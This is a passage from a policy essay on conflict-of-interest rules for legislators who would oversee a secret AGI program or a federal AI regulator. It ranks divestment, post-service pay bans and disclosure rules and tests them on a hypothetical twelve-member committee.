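| 1 | Sell AI investments before the first briefing and buy no more | Owning shares, and most trading on secrets | Tax, and possibly some lost gains | Easy, from account records | Chamber rule, or a statute for both chambers |
| 2 | Take no pay from AI companies for at least a year after leaving | Later jobs, in part | High for someone with good offers | Easy, from payments | Statute |
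| 3 | Buy no AI investments for a year after leaving | Delayed trading on secrets | Small | Easy, from account records | Statute |
| 4 | Accept no campaign gifts from suppliers' executives | Direct gifts, but not super PACs | Harder fundraising | Easy, since the gifts are public | Statute |
| 5 | Let a cleared examiner audit trades | Some trading on secrets | Privacy | Hard, because timing proves little | Chamber rule |
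| 6 | Step aside from individual decisions | Owning shares, for one decision at a time | Lost influence | Often hard, because members can dispute the connection | Committee or chamber rule |
| 7 | Report trades within days | None directly | Very small | Easy for late reports | Chamber rule or statute |

The pay ban ranks second to a sale of shares because it only delays the reward, while a sale removes the shares completely. A supplier can promise an overseer a board seat that begins in 13 months, and no investigator would find a payment before then. Some people would still put the ban first, because a later job can be worth far more than the loss on a shareholding.

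Secrecy weakens the rule on campaign gifts. Courts have upheld special limits on gifts from government contractors, but a ban that named the program's contractors would reveal who they are. A court could easily reject a ban that covered every AI company, because it would restrict many people who have no contract.

Quick disclosure ranks last because members can ignore it at little risk. Greenblatt notes that 20 days after her election, Senator-elect Harriet Hageman reported more than 160 trades months late, including trades in Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft shares. The public would learn little about a secret program even from a punctual report, though an examiner with access to the briefing log might find it useful.

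A committee can, on its own, require its aides to sell their shares, as the Senate Armed Services Committee does. Aides on an AGI committee should face the same rules as members, since they would read many of the same documents. But the full chamber chooses a committee's members, mostly by approving the parties' lists. Party leaders could therefore act fastest, by refusing to nominate anyone who had not sold their shares. They would not need a vote, but they could also drop the policy as soon as it became inconvenient.

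A chamber rule would be harder to drop, though the House must readopt its rules every two years. For a joint committee, the House and Senate could each adopt the same rule. Restrictions on former members need a statute, because a chamber cannot expel someone who has already left.

### Conflict rules for an AI regulator

Congress could also write these rules into a law creating a federal AI regulator. If it put the regulator inside an executive department, the existing criminal law on conflicts of interest would cover the regulator's officials. The regulator could add its own list of banned investments. The Postal Service has such a list for its governors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

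None of this would apply to legislators. Even if a bill created a carefully protected regulator, the members who set its budget could still own shares in every company it regulated, unless the bill expressly covered them. Some of the bills on members' finances that the research service reviewed in June 2026 single out defense contractors, digital assets or companies tied to foreign adversaries, but the service describes none that singles out AI companies.

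In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license advanced AI. The outline called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's personnel but proposed none for members of Congress.

A conflict-of-interest rule would be easier to write for legislators who oversee an ordinary regulator than for those who oversee a secret program, because the public would know which companies the regulator covered. But it would affect many more people. The House Energy and Commerce Committee alone has about ten members with AI investments, and they would all have to sell those investments or move to another committee.

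### A committee of twelve

Suppose party leaders have picked twelve members to oversee a secret AGI project, and none of them has sold anything yet:

| Member | Interest | What the rules would do |
|---|---|---|
| A (chair) | $500,000 of Nvidia shares | A sells |
| B | $1.2 million in an S&P 500 fund | Nothing |
| C | Husband will receive $200,000 of shares from a cloud company | C gives up the seat |
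| D | $150,000 in a semiconductor fund | D sells |
| E | 5 percent of a private AI startup | E sells quickly or gives up the seat |
| F | $80,000 of shares in a small cable maker that is secretly a supplier | Nothing, because the company isn't on the list |
| G | Wife has options that pay off if Nvidia falls | She closes them |
| H | $150,000 in campaign gifts from a chipmaker's PAC and executives | The executives' gifts stop, if courts allow it |
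| I | A super PAC funded by AI investors spent $2 million to elect I | Nothing |
| J | Retiring next year and hoping for a supplier's board seat | J has to wait at least a year |
| K | A chip factory in the district employs 3,000 people | Nothing |
| L | Believes the country must build AGI before its rivals | Nothing |

The sale requirement resolves the conflicts of five of the twelve overseers. A, D and G sell their investments, and the parties replace C and probably E. Replacing overseers keeps the balance between the parties, which might shift if they stepped aside from individual votes instead.

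The chair's financial exposure would shrink a lot but not disappear. If A moves the whole $500,000 into an S&P 500 fund, an 8 percent fall in Nvidia alone would cost A about $3,200 instead of $40,000. An 8 percent fall in all eight large AI companies would still cost A about $12,000. B, who never owned an AI company's shares directly, would lose about $28,900 in the same fall and would now have the largest measurable stake in AI as a whole.

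F is the most awkward case. A large contract could double the price of a small company's shares, which would earn F $80,000. Program staff might recognize the company's name on F's disclosure form, but by the time they told F to sell, F might already have heard about the contract. The sale could also tip off anyone watching. The cleanest solution is to make all twelve sell all their shares in individual companies before they start, which goes further than the Federal Reserve's ban on buying them. For so few people, that is probably worth the extra cost. The public list would still be needed for private stakes, spouses' pay and later jobs.

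Suppose the committee has to decide whether to pause the program for six months after a worrying safety test. Without any rules, everyone except G has some reason to vote no. A real committee would be less lopsided, since most members of Congress own no AI shares. But even with the rules, B, I, K and L would have the same reasons to vote no, and K and L might be the hardest to persuade.

### Party loyalty, local jobs and belief in the project

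Critics could reasonably say that K and L are the normal case and that rules about shares address the wrong problem. A member who blocks a project favored by their own party's president may lose the next primary and a salary of $174,000 a year. Few people would let $40,000 in Nvidia shares decide whether they take that risk. A member with 3,000 chip workers among their constituents would defend the program without owning any shares, and so would one who sincerely thought a rival country was about to build AGI first. Research on campaign money supports this argument, since most of the apparent effect of donations on votes disappears once researchers account for party, district and general views.

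The critics are probably right about most votes. But party loyalty pulls Democrats and Republicans in different directions, so it partly cancels out on a mixed committee, while AI shares pull their owners in both parties toward more spending. Voters also know a member's party and whether the district has a factory, and can take both into account.

Much of a committee's work is not a party matter. Party leaders are unlikely to tell members whether to ask for a second set of safety tests or read an appendix on chip deliveries. Private interests probably influence small decisions like these more than they influence closely watched votes.

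The few members who understand the technology could still serve under strict rules if they sold their investments. A former chip engineer would keep her expertise after selling her shares, and tax deferral would make selling easier. The committee would lose only people who cared more about the investment than the seat, or who had private stakes they couldn't sell in time. It could still hear from them as witnesses if they had clearance.

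Financial rules can't make a committee skeptical of a project that all its members support. Party leaders would have to appoint some doubters, and the committee's rules would have to let the minority call witnesses and demand documents without the chair's permission.
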